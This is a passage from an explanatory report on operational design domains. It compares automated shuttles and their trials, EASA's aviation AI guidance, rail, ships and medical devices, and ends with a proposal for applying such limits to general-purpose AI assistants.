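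The standard gives an important role to the dispatcher, the person or control centre that sends vehicles out. The vehicle starts in standby, where it stays still and checks that conditions are within its ODD. It may begin driving only when those conditions hold, its data recorder is running and the dispatcher has told it to start. Either the dispatcher or a passenger can order an emergency stop. If the vehicle has to leave its planned route, the dispatcher must confirm that this will not create a hazard.

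Five events make the vehicle perform a minimal risk manoeuvre:

- It meets a hazard it cannot handle.
- A fault affects its driving.
- It loses a communications link that it needs for safety.
- It is about to leave its ODD.
- It does not receive the dispatcher's authorisation to proceed when it needs one.

The last of these would cover the campus shuttle's missing rule for an operator who has left the desk.

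After the stop, the dispatcher must confirm the vehicle's return to standby, and the vehicle needs another command before it drives. These steps prevent a vehicle from restarting into a danger it has assessed incorrectly, but they can create a backlog like Waymo's in San Francisco if many vehicles stop together.

ISO (2021) requires a vehicle making an emergency stop to brake to a standstill, report its state to the dispatcher and warn people outside, for example with hazard lights. A button that cuts all power, like the one in Tokyo, would make it difficult to send the report and warn people. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2020), the draft of the standard, also required the recorder to have space for at least one more safety-critical event before the vehicle could start.

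The tests deal with the situations a slow shuttle is most likely to meet:

| Test | What the testers set or vary |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian, in three situations | Walking speed, angle of approach, starting distance to the side and time to reach the meeting point; one situation adds other vehicles |
| Cyclist | Riding speed and time to reach the meeting point |
| Turning a corner | A hazard that the vehicle meets in the turn |
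| False positives | Situations in which the vehicle should not react as if there were a hazard |
| Drivable area | Its length, width and curvature, with the way clear and then blocked |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre | The trigger, and where on the path it occurs |

The standard's contents list, published by the German standards body DIN, has separate parameters for each pedestrian situation. The extra vehicles in one situation probably hide the pedestrian, since the standard has separate requirements for open and obstructed views. Light levels have the same boundaries as in the British specification. An annex suggests test speeds, but it is informative, so testers do not have to use them.

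The standard would have helped with some of the earlier incidents. It requires a vehicle to warn road users in a hazardous situation, which includes a lorry reversing towards it, so a compliant shuttle in Las Vegas would have sounded its own warning. But no test procedure specifically covers passengers falling, and the tests concentrate on the vehicle rather than on guards, crossings or the meaning of "priority". A shuttle could therefore pass them all and still run on a site like the one in Tokyo.

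ISO intends buyers and regulators to cite the standard in procurement. It gives buyers a useful minimum, but they should also require a limit on falls, a horn that works without an attendant, and a written plan for each crossing.

### A former railway in Eiheiji

Eiheiji, a town in central Japan, has one of the best-documented protected routes. Its shuttles are converted electric golf carts that follow a guide wire along about 2 km of disused railway, now a path for pedestrians and cyclists. The transport ministry's approval of the earlier Level 3 version, 国土交通省's *永平寺ラストマイル自動運転車（レベル３）の認可*, sets out a short ODD:

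| Attribute | Condition |
|---|---|
| Route | About 2 km of path with a guide wire and radio tags |
| Weather and light | No rain or snow so heavy that the shuttle cannot detect pedestrians; no dense fog; no night driving |
| Traffic | No emergency vehicle on the path |
| Speed | Up to 12 km/h |
| Vehicle and surface | The shuttle is on the wire and can sense its magnetic field; no ice |

The guide-wire condition is easy to monitor because the signal disappears when the shuttle leaves the wire. The weather condition is much harder to monitor because the shuttle would have to detect that rain was causing it to miss pedestrians. A rainfall limit in millimetres per hour, backed by tests, would avoid this problem.

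Even this path needed physical changes. 国土交通省's *福井県永平寺町における無人自動運転移動サービスの試験運行の概要* (2020), an outline of the trial service, counts 12 places where public roads cross the route and mentions mirrors and movable bollards at two locations. The service also closed in January and February, so nobody had to show that it could drive through the worst of the winter.

Another document from 国土交通省 records that officials widened the permission in steps. In February 2020, they let one remote driver operate two carts, and in June they extended this to carts with nobody on board. In November, they let one driver operate three. Level 3 service followed in March 2021.

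The ministry approved the Level 4 version in March 2023, according to 国土交通省's *国内初！ 運転者を必要としない自動運転車（レベル４）の認可について* (2023). This version needs no driver on board or elsewhere, and can stop safely by itself after a fault or a sudden change in the weather. 国土交通省's *国内初！運転者を配置しないレベル４での自動運転移動サービスの開始について* (2023) lists two more steps required before the service could start: a registration to carry paying passengers and a permit for Level 4 driving from the prefecture's public safety commission. The service began on 21 May.

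In October 2023, a shuttle hit a bicycle parked at the side of the path. AFP's *Japan's first fully autonomous vehicle suspended* reports that none of the four passengers was injured and that the service stopped.

Speed was probably not the problem, because at 12 km/h the shuttle could have stopped gently in 4 m and the bicycle was not moving. The shuttle should also have been able to handle a bicycle, since the path was for cyclists and the Level 3 approval described a system that detects bicycles and other obstacles. Either it did not detect the bicycle or it misjudged the space beside it, and both would be failures inside the ODD. A protected route reduces the variety of objects a shuttle meets, but the shuttle still has to recognise the ordinary ones.

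### Removing the operator in Tallinn

At Tallinn Airport in Estonia, small electric shuttles carry maintenance workers, tools and equipment between hangars. AviationPros reports that the regulator authorised the Estonian manufacturer, Auve Tech, to remove the on-board safety operators in August 2026. Auve Tech says this is Europe's first authorised automated airport passenger service without an on-board safety operator.

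The eight-passenger shuttles use cameras and lidar and follow predefined routes through an area they share with aircraft, ground equipment and other airport vehicles. The area is busy, but the airport has far more control over who enters it and how they drive than a city has over a street. A shuttle there is unlikely to meet a child chasing a ball, but it has to recognise things that no urban ODD would include, such as an aircraft under tow.

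The company began testing in 2023, started commercial service in 2025 and removed the operators in 2026. This resembles the gradual sequence of readiness gates that a cautious buyer would ask for.

The shuttles cover about 1,000 km a week and, according to Auve Tech, drive 99.9% of that distance autonomously. This percentage doesn't show how often people intervene, because the remaining 1 km a week could be a single tow back to the depot or 50 interventions of 20 m each. The mileage is also far too small to show that deaths will be rare.

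Each vehicle still has its own remote supervisor, so removing the onboard operator frees a seat and takes one person out of danger but does not by itself reduce the number of staff. Auve Tech is developing a system that would let one supervisor oversee several shuttles. That would be a separate change in the safety case, because a supervisor watching one vehicle can notice a problem before the shuttle sends an alert, while a supervisor watching several would depend much more on alarms.

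### From a campus to a street in Stuttgart

The research institute Fraunhofer IAO began regularly running BumbleB, an automated shuttle in Stuttgart, on a private research campus in April 2026. In November, the institute announced that Germany's motor transport authority had approved tests on Nobelstraße, a public street between the campus and a suburban railway station. The announcement, published by idw as *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026), says the partners obtained the permit within a year.

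The permit is for testing, so it does not show that the authority considers BumbleB ready for regular public service. It matters because the institute can now gather evidence on the road where it wants to provide the service. Drivers on Nobelstraße may never have heard of the shuttle, whereas on the campus the site owner can tell staff about it, set speed limits and move parked cars.

The partners built BumbleB by combining an open-source driving system with a vehicle from the engineering company Bertrandt. This could make the project easier for another town to copy. But the software's performance elsewhere would be weak evidence of how this shuttle would perform, because the sensors, brakes and route would differ.

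### Do protected routes lead to wider operation?

"Expansion" can mean several things, and the documented services have mostly changed one at a time:

| Service | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Eiheiji | Automation rose from Level 2 to Level 4; one remote operator went from two carts to three | The same 2 km section, with a limit of 12 km/h at Levels 3 and 4 |
| Tallinn | A remote supervisor replaced the on-board operator | Predefined routes within the airport; one supervisor per shuttle |
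| Stuttgart | Tests moved from a campus to a public street | The shuttle is still on trial |
| Las Vegas | The pilot ended in October 2018 after its planned year | The shuttle kept an attendant |

Eiheiji's shuttles became much more automated, but their ODD hardly grew. One member of a working group at Japan's industry ministry said this very limited ODD would not be enough for wider adoption, according to the group's notes (経済産業省, *令和４年度自動走行ビジネス検討会 自動運転移動・物流サービス社会実装 WG*, 2022).

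A cart that always stops in time at 12 km/h can detect people about 4 m away, but a vehicle on a 50 km/h road has to detect them at 47 m, where a pedestrian fills a much smaller part of the camera image. Years of good service at the lower speed would therefore provide almost no evidence about detection at the longer distance.

Other results transfer better because they matter on almost any route. An operator can learn how often doors jam, how reliable the radio link is, how quickly staff reach a stranded shuttle and whether passengers use their seat belts. The Las Vegas service carried 32,827 riders in 1,515 hours, about 22 an hour, from which the city learned something about demand but much less about safety. Even if nobody was seriously injured in those hours, the city could conclude with 95% confidence only that serious injuries happened less than once in about 500 hours.

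Many trials do not last long enough to produce even this much evidence. SIP-adus, a Japanese government research programme, counted 18 rural trial sites by June 2021. One of them, Kamikoani, had become a regular service in November 2019 and had covered more than 6,000 km. That averages roughly 75 km a week, less than a tenth of the distance in Tallinn. The Tokyo buses stopped running in the athletes' village when the Games ended. Local Motors, which made the Whitby shuttle and others tried by US cities and universities, closed in January 2022. When a manufacturer closes, even for reasons unrelated to safety, its customers lose the people who understand the software and can update it.

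Japan's transport ministry (国土交通省) knew of one incident related to automated functions in its supported trials in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024. It attributes the rise to the growing scale of the trials. It counted another 14 incidents in 2024 that were unrelated to those functions, four of them vehicle faults. Without the distance driven each year, these figures don't show whether the risk per kilometre rose or fell.

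There is also a case for keeping shuttles in protected environments. Airport people movers are useful even though they never moved onto city streets. The Tallinn shuttles are useful too if they reliably carry staff and tools between hangars, even if Auve Tech never sells one to a city. But it would be dangerous to treat their record there as evidence that they are safe on a very different road.

An operator that wants a wider ODD can use a protected route to prepare for it. BumbleB's operators, for example, could place obstacles on the campus at the distances they expect on Nobelstraße and record how far away the sensors detect each one. They could also count how often cars pass close by or park across the path. If only a few such encounters occur on the campus in six months, the shuttle has had little testing for the street, however many kilometres it has driven.

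## How aviation, rail, medicine and general-purpose AI apply the idea

Aircraft, trains, ships and medical devices also have stated limits of use, though the names for these limits differ. The response when conditions exceed them also differs, because an aircraft on final approach cannot stop and wait as a shuttle can.

### Two sets of conditions for one aircraft

Aircraft manuals have long given limits such as a maximum speed. These limits are too coarse for designing a machine-learning component, which may work at any permitted speed but fail when the sun shines into its camera. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, therefore separated two sets of conditions in a March 2024 concept paper. The "operational domain" covers the whole AI-based system. The ODD covers only the "AI/ML constituent", the trained model together with the ordinary hardware and software that prepare its inputs and process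 its outputs. EASA's operational domain describes a design, so it differs from the target operational domain that a buyer surveys.

One of EASA's examples is a visual landing system made by Daedalean. A forward-looking camera is its only external sensor. The system finds the runway and, during the final descent, shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the planned path. Its operational domain covers small aircraft, hard-surface runways, daylight and weather clear enough to fly by sight.

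The camera component receives only pixels, so engineers have to restate these conditions as properties of an image. With invented figures, part of the result might be:

| Operational domain of the landing system | ODD of the camera component |
|---|---|
| Runway at least 18 m wide, up to 3.5 km away | Runway at least 30 pixels wide in the image |
| Daylight, clear weather | Brightness and contrast within set ranges |
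| Normal engine vibration | Blur of no more than 2 pixels |

Suppose the camera's lens and resolution give

runway width in pixels = 3,500 × width in metres / distance in metres.

A runway 30 m wide then reaches 30 pixels at 3.5 km, but one 18 m wide reaches it only at 2.1 km. At 120 km/h, the pilot would have guidance for the last 63 seconds before the narrow runway, compared with 105 seconds for the wider one. The two columns therefore do not match, and the engineers have to improve the camera, exclude narrow runways or make the permitted distance depend on the runway's width. EASA allows parameters to depend on each other in this way and asks applicants to trace each ODD parameter to its counterpart in the operational domain, if it has one.

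An ODD range may be narrower than the corresponding range for the whole system. If the aircraft may fly in haze that the camera component cannot handle, another part of the system has to handle those conditions, for example by withdrawing the guidance. In exceptional cases, the ODD range may be wider. For example, training on slightly steeper approaches than the aircraft will fly might improve performance near the limit.

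*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla et al., 2023) contrasts its data-centred method with the scenario-based ODDs of self-driving vehicles. This method suits a landing aid because runways are predictable but vary enormously in appearance. Translating one set of conditions into the other remains difficult. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA sets high-level objectives but gives only limited guidance on how to do it.

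### What the data must cover

EASA requires applicants to sample their training, validation and test data independently and to cover every part of the ODD in the expected proportions.

Training and test sets can easily lose their independence when the data come from video. A camera taking ten pictures a second records 600 images in a one-minute approach, but they all show the same runway in the same light. If half went into the training set and half into the test set, the model would be tested on scenes almost identical to those it was trained on. EASA forbids the two sets from sharing any data point, but neighbouring images are technically different data points, so a careful applicant would separate the sets by flight, and preferably by airport.

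Proportions can also mislead if an applicant checks them one parameter at a time, as Stefani and colleagues do. Half the images might show a low sun and half a wet runway, as expected, yet every wet runway might appear at noon. EASA also warns that simple parameters may not describe images in enough depth, since nobody can list every possible background.

The coverage objective has two main parts. The test data must cover the whole ODD with the "necessary" level of completeness and representativeness, and the evaluation of the model's performance must cover all pairs of ODD parameters. EASA does not fix how finely to divide each parameter, so two applicants could both report full coverage after very different amounts of testing. Pairs also leave gaps, as they do for the shuttle. These four tests include every pair of values for three conditions:

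| Runway | Sun | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | High | Short |
| Dry | Low | Long |
| Wet | High | Long |
| Wet | Low | Short |

None of them has a wet runway, a low sun and a long distance together, which is probably the hardest case.

EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the model could perform in service than in development. One formula from statistical learning theory gives

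gap < √((*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*))/*N*),

where *N* is the number of training examples, *d* measures the complexity of the family of models and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With *d* and *N* both at one million and *δ* at 5%, the gap could be as large as 83 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks.

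It suggests bounds from a separate test set as an alternative, since these do not depend on the model's complexity. With *n* independent test images, a standard result gives 95% confidence that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than √(ln 20/(2*n*)). For a margin of one percentage point, *n* is about 15,000. If each approach supplies only a few independent images, the test set requires thousands of approaches. The bound describes an average over the conditions sampled. It gives no assurance about night landings if the test images all show daylight, and little about a rare combination of conditions within the ODD.

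### When the landing aid should withdraw

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses runway detection to distinguish three threats a monitor may have to detect. At night, the image is outside the ODD. In daylight, an image of a runway with unusual surroundings may be inside the ODD but unlike anything in the training data. The model may also fail on an ordinary image that resembles its training data. A light meter would detect the first threat but not the other two.

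Whatever the cause, the system can flag its guidance as invalid, and the pilot can land by sight. This fallback works because the operational domain requires daylight and clear weather. Fog, where guidance would be most valuable, would block the pilot's view of the runway as well as make the camera's task harder. To extend the system to fog, the manufacturer would need another fallback, such as a radio-based landing aid or enough fuel to fly elsewhere.

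### EASA's limits and its newer proposals

EASA's 2024 guidance is non-binding and excludes the riskiest uses. For models trained on labelled examples, the agency said it would initially accept only components that contain no items at the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft, which apply where failure could have the most serious effects. It also excluded models that keep learning in service.

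EASA has since begun to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wrote them in response to the EU AI Act's requirements and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The aviation news service AIN reported that this was the first of two stages, with the second, for particular areas of aviation, due in 2026 (*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025).

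In June 2026, the agency also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), this version adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Advanced automation affects the landing example because an absent pilot cannot land by sight.

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests questions to ask an applicant, including where the boundaries of the operational domain lie and what nobody should use the system for. The second question is useful because a list of permitted conditions may not reveal a tempting misuse, such as relying on a daylight landing aid at dusk.

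The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* draws on EASA's framework because the existing certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning. A special condition lets a regulator add requirements for a novel feature without waiting for a general rule.

The aviation method may also help carmakers. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe's doctoral proposal at the Technical University of Ilmenau, uses EASA's objectives to link each driving scenario in an ODD to the data that contain it. Engineers could then find scenarios without data and remove data that belong to no scenario. Rabe has not yet tested whether a smaller dataset chosen this way preserves a model's performance.

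### Trains and ships

A train's operational context includes its line, gradients, signalling, speed limits, platforms and the grip between wheel and rail. The track steers the train and the signalling system keeps other trains out of the section ahead, which removes much of the driving task. Fences and platform doors keep people off the track. Lille has run a driverless metro this way since 1983, long before software could reliably recognise pedestrians.

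Trains need this protection because they stop so slowly. A train braking at 0.7 m/s² from 160 km/h takes 1.4 km to stop, often farther than a driver or camera can see. If wet leaves reduce the braking to 0.3 m/s², the distance grows to 3.3 km. Better sensors would not help much if a car drove onto a level crossing 500 m ahead, so the railway has to keep the track clear. It also has to know when poor grip has made its normal spacing between trains too short.

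On a controlled track, much of the safety argument therefore depends on the site rather than the train, and a broken fence matters as much as a broken sensor. A tram on a shared street loses most of this advantage because cars and pedestrians can enter its path at any time, so its ODD has to resemble that of a road vehicle.

For autonomous ships, the usual term is "operational envelope". It covers conditions such as wind, waves, visibility and traffic, and states whether people or the automated system are in control in each situation. For example, an automated ferry might be able to handle visibility down to 1 km by itself, and down to 300 m with a remote operator in control. If fog reduces visibility to 600 m, the ferry is outside the automated system's limits but still within the operational envelope, provided an operator is ready.

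Under that arrangement, the crew or the control centre is part of the specification, so an owner who replaces two operators with one changes the envelope even if the ship and its route stay the same. The division of control must also allow time for a handover, especially in a busy harbour.

Stopping is less useful at sea than on a road. A ship without power that drifts at 0.5 m/s moves 900 m in half an hour, perhaps onto rocks. A ship may be able to anchor in shallow water, hold its position with thrusters or continue slowly in open sea, so the fallback depends on the location as well as the fault. Judging the ship's conduct is also difficult, because the international collision rules refer to the "ordinary practice of seamen", a standard as open to argument as that of a competent and careful driver.

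### Medical devices and the patients they are for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices for an intended use, which is their general purpose. A device's indications for use specify the disease or condition and the patients it is for. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for eye disease caused by diabetes. Its indications covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the disease, and specified the camera required.

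A medical device's indications for use resemble an ODD, but a doctor has more freedom to go outside them than a robotaxi has to leave its ODD. The doctor may use an approved device on a patient the indications don't cover, and the software may be unable to detect this. The limits are therefore partly advice to a professional, and they become enforceable only if the device checks them, for instance by rejecting images from an unsupported camera.

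A 2018 study shows why the equipment matters. Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital built a system that reads three-dimensional eye scans and recommends how urgently to treat the patient. It made the wrong recommendation for 5.5% of 997 patients on the type of scanner used for training, and for 46.6% of 116 patients on another manufacturer's scanner. The researchers then used scans from the second scanner to retrain the part of the system that identifies tissue, and the error rate on that scanner fell to 3.4%.

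The disease was the same, but the new scanner took the system outside the conditions it was designed for. This would have been easy to prevent, because software can usually read the scanner's model from the image file and refer an unsupported scan to a specialist. An indication for use that named only the disease would not have excluded the new scanner. The 3.4% error rate after retraining is based on four errors, so the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 9%. That is a large improvement, but it does not establish that the retrained system was better on the new scanner than on the old one.

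A change in the patient population is harder to detect. Suppose a test finds 87% of people with a disease and correctly clears 91% of those without it. If 24% of patients have the disease, about three-quarters of the positive results are correct. At a clinic where only 5% have it, about one-third are correct, even though the test detects and clears patients at the same rates. A single result can't reveal this difference, so the clinic has to monitor results over many patients, whereas a shuttle can compare each rainfall reading with a limit.

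The FDA also lets a manufacturer propose a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

For the eye-scan system, a plan might let the manufacturer add support for another scanner if tests on 1,000 patients show an error rate no higher than 5%. This allows faster updates than reopening the approval each time. But if all 1,000 patients come from one hospital, the tests may miss a problem that appears elsewhere, even if the new scanner is safe at that hospital.

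### Khlaaf's proposal for general-purpose AI

General-purpose models, such as those that answer questions in ordinary language, have no natural equivalent of a route or a disease. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that each model has too many uses for its overall risk to be assessed in practice. Khlaaf compares these models with aircraft, because regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf argues that developers should likewise define an ODD and assess the risk separately for each intended use.

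The proposed ODD has five categories. The right-hand column applies them to an invented assistant that answers shuttle passengers' questions and books seats:

| Category | What it covers | Shuttle assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as health, law or transport | Travel information and bookings |
| Users and agents | Users, people whose data the system holds, and people who label data or oversee results | Passengers and the staff who take over difficult requests |
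| Vector | The part through which harm could arise, such as data, model, software or interface | Chat window, timetable, booking tool |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and others | Passengers who use a wheelchair or write in another language |
| Assets | Data, computing resources, money, people | Travel records and payments |

Assessors define the use and the level of detail, then go through the categories and their interactions. For each hazard, they record the trigger and possible effects, and rate its severity and likelihood. They add safeguards, rate the hazard again and repeat until the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, Khlaaf describes a skin-cancer classifier whose training data include too few people with darker skin. It may mistake their cancers for harmless marks, a hazard Khlaaf rates as critical and probable in the sample entry.

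The method helps assessors ask questions that a test of average accuracy would miss. But most of its categories help them find hazards rather than define operating conditions. A vehicle can check whether it is raining, but a system can't check whether it has moved outside "assets". The shuttle assistant would still need limits, such as which passengers may use it and how much money it may spend. Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihood to future work, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Unless assessors agreed on figures, they could interpret "probable" very differently.

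### Inputs that nobody can list

The main objection to an ODD for such a system is that a passenger can type anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word messages. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Dividing them into ranges, as engineers do with rainfall, doesn't help much, because adding "not" can reverse a request. A filter for rejecting questions unrelated to travel is usually another learned model, which also makes errors.

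Developers who cannot narrow the model can still narrow its deployment. Suppose they replace the assistant's chat window with menus for choosing an origin, a destination and a departure time. Five stops allow 20 journeys, and a 12-hour day has 48 quarter-hour departure slots, so there are only 960 possible requests. Engineers could test them all, although an ordinary timetable program could then do the same job.

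A more useful compromise is to accept free text but restrict what the system can do with it. The model may turn a passenger's message into a stop and a time, while ordinary software looks up the answer, asks the passenger to confirm and blocks bookings of more than two seats. If the model misinterprets the message, the passenger might get the wrong bus, but the model cannot send emails or give medical advice. Engineers can list the permitted actions and test the software that enforces those limits, even though they cannot list every possible input.

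This answer is convincing for the shuttle assistant but weak for an assistant that must give open-ended advice or control many tools. Restricting such an assistant to actions that are easy to check would remove the reason for using it. Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. An assistant that is allowed to read private records and send messages could disclose a record, even if each action seemed harmless when engineers tested it alone.

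A developer may intend a model for timetable questions, but a customer with full access can connect it to a payment system. The organisation that deploys the model therefore has to maintain the limits on its use, which means taking responsibility for the risk assessment and repeating it when the organisation changes the model, the tools or the users.

### Where the method transfers

The conditions need to be measurable, the limits enforceable and the fallback safe. The cases above differ in how well they meet these requirements:

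| System | Measurable conditions | Enforceable limits | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus shuttle | Mostly, though unfamiliar objects are difficult | The shuttle slows or stops itself | A stop, if the place is safe |
| Daylight landing aid | Light and runway size, but not every background | Validity flags and the pilot | The pilot lands by sight |
| Metro on closed track | Track occupancy and speed | Signals, fences and platform doors | A stop before the next train |
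| Autonomous ship | Wind and visibility, with traffic harder to judge | Onboard system and remote operator | Depends on depth, weather and nearby hazards |
| Eye-scan software | Scanner type at once, patient mix only over time | Software can reject unsupported scans | A specialist reads the scan |
| Open-ended chatbot | Users and tools, but not the meaning of every message | Access controls and limits on actions | A person takes over, if the system detects the need |

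A strong arrangement in one column can reduce what is needed in another. A metro system needs little ability to recognise pedestrians because fences and doors keep them off the track. But measurement cannot make up for a missing fallback. Even if a landing aid correctly detects fog at the last moment, the landing is safe only if the pilot can see the runway, use another aid or climb away.
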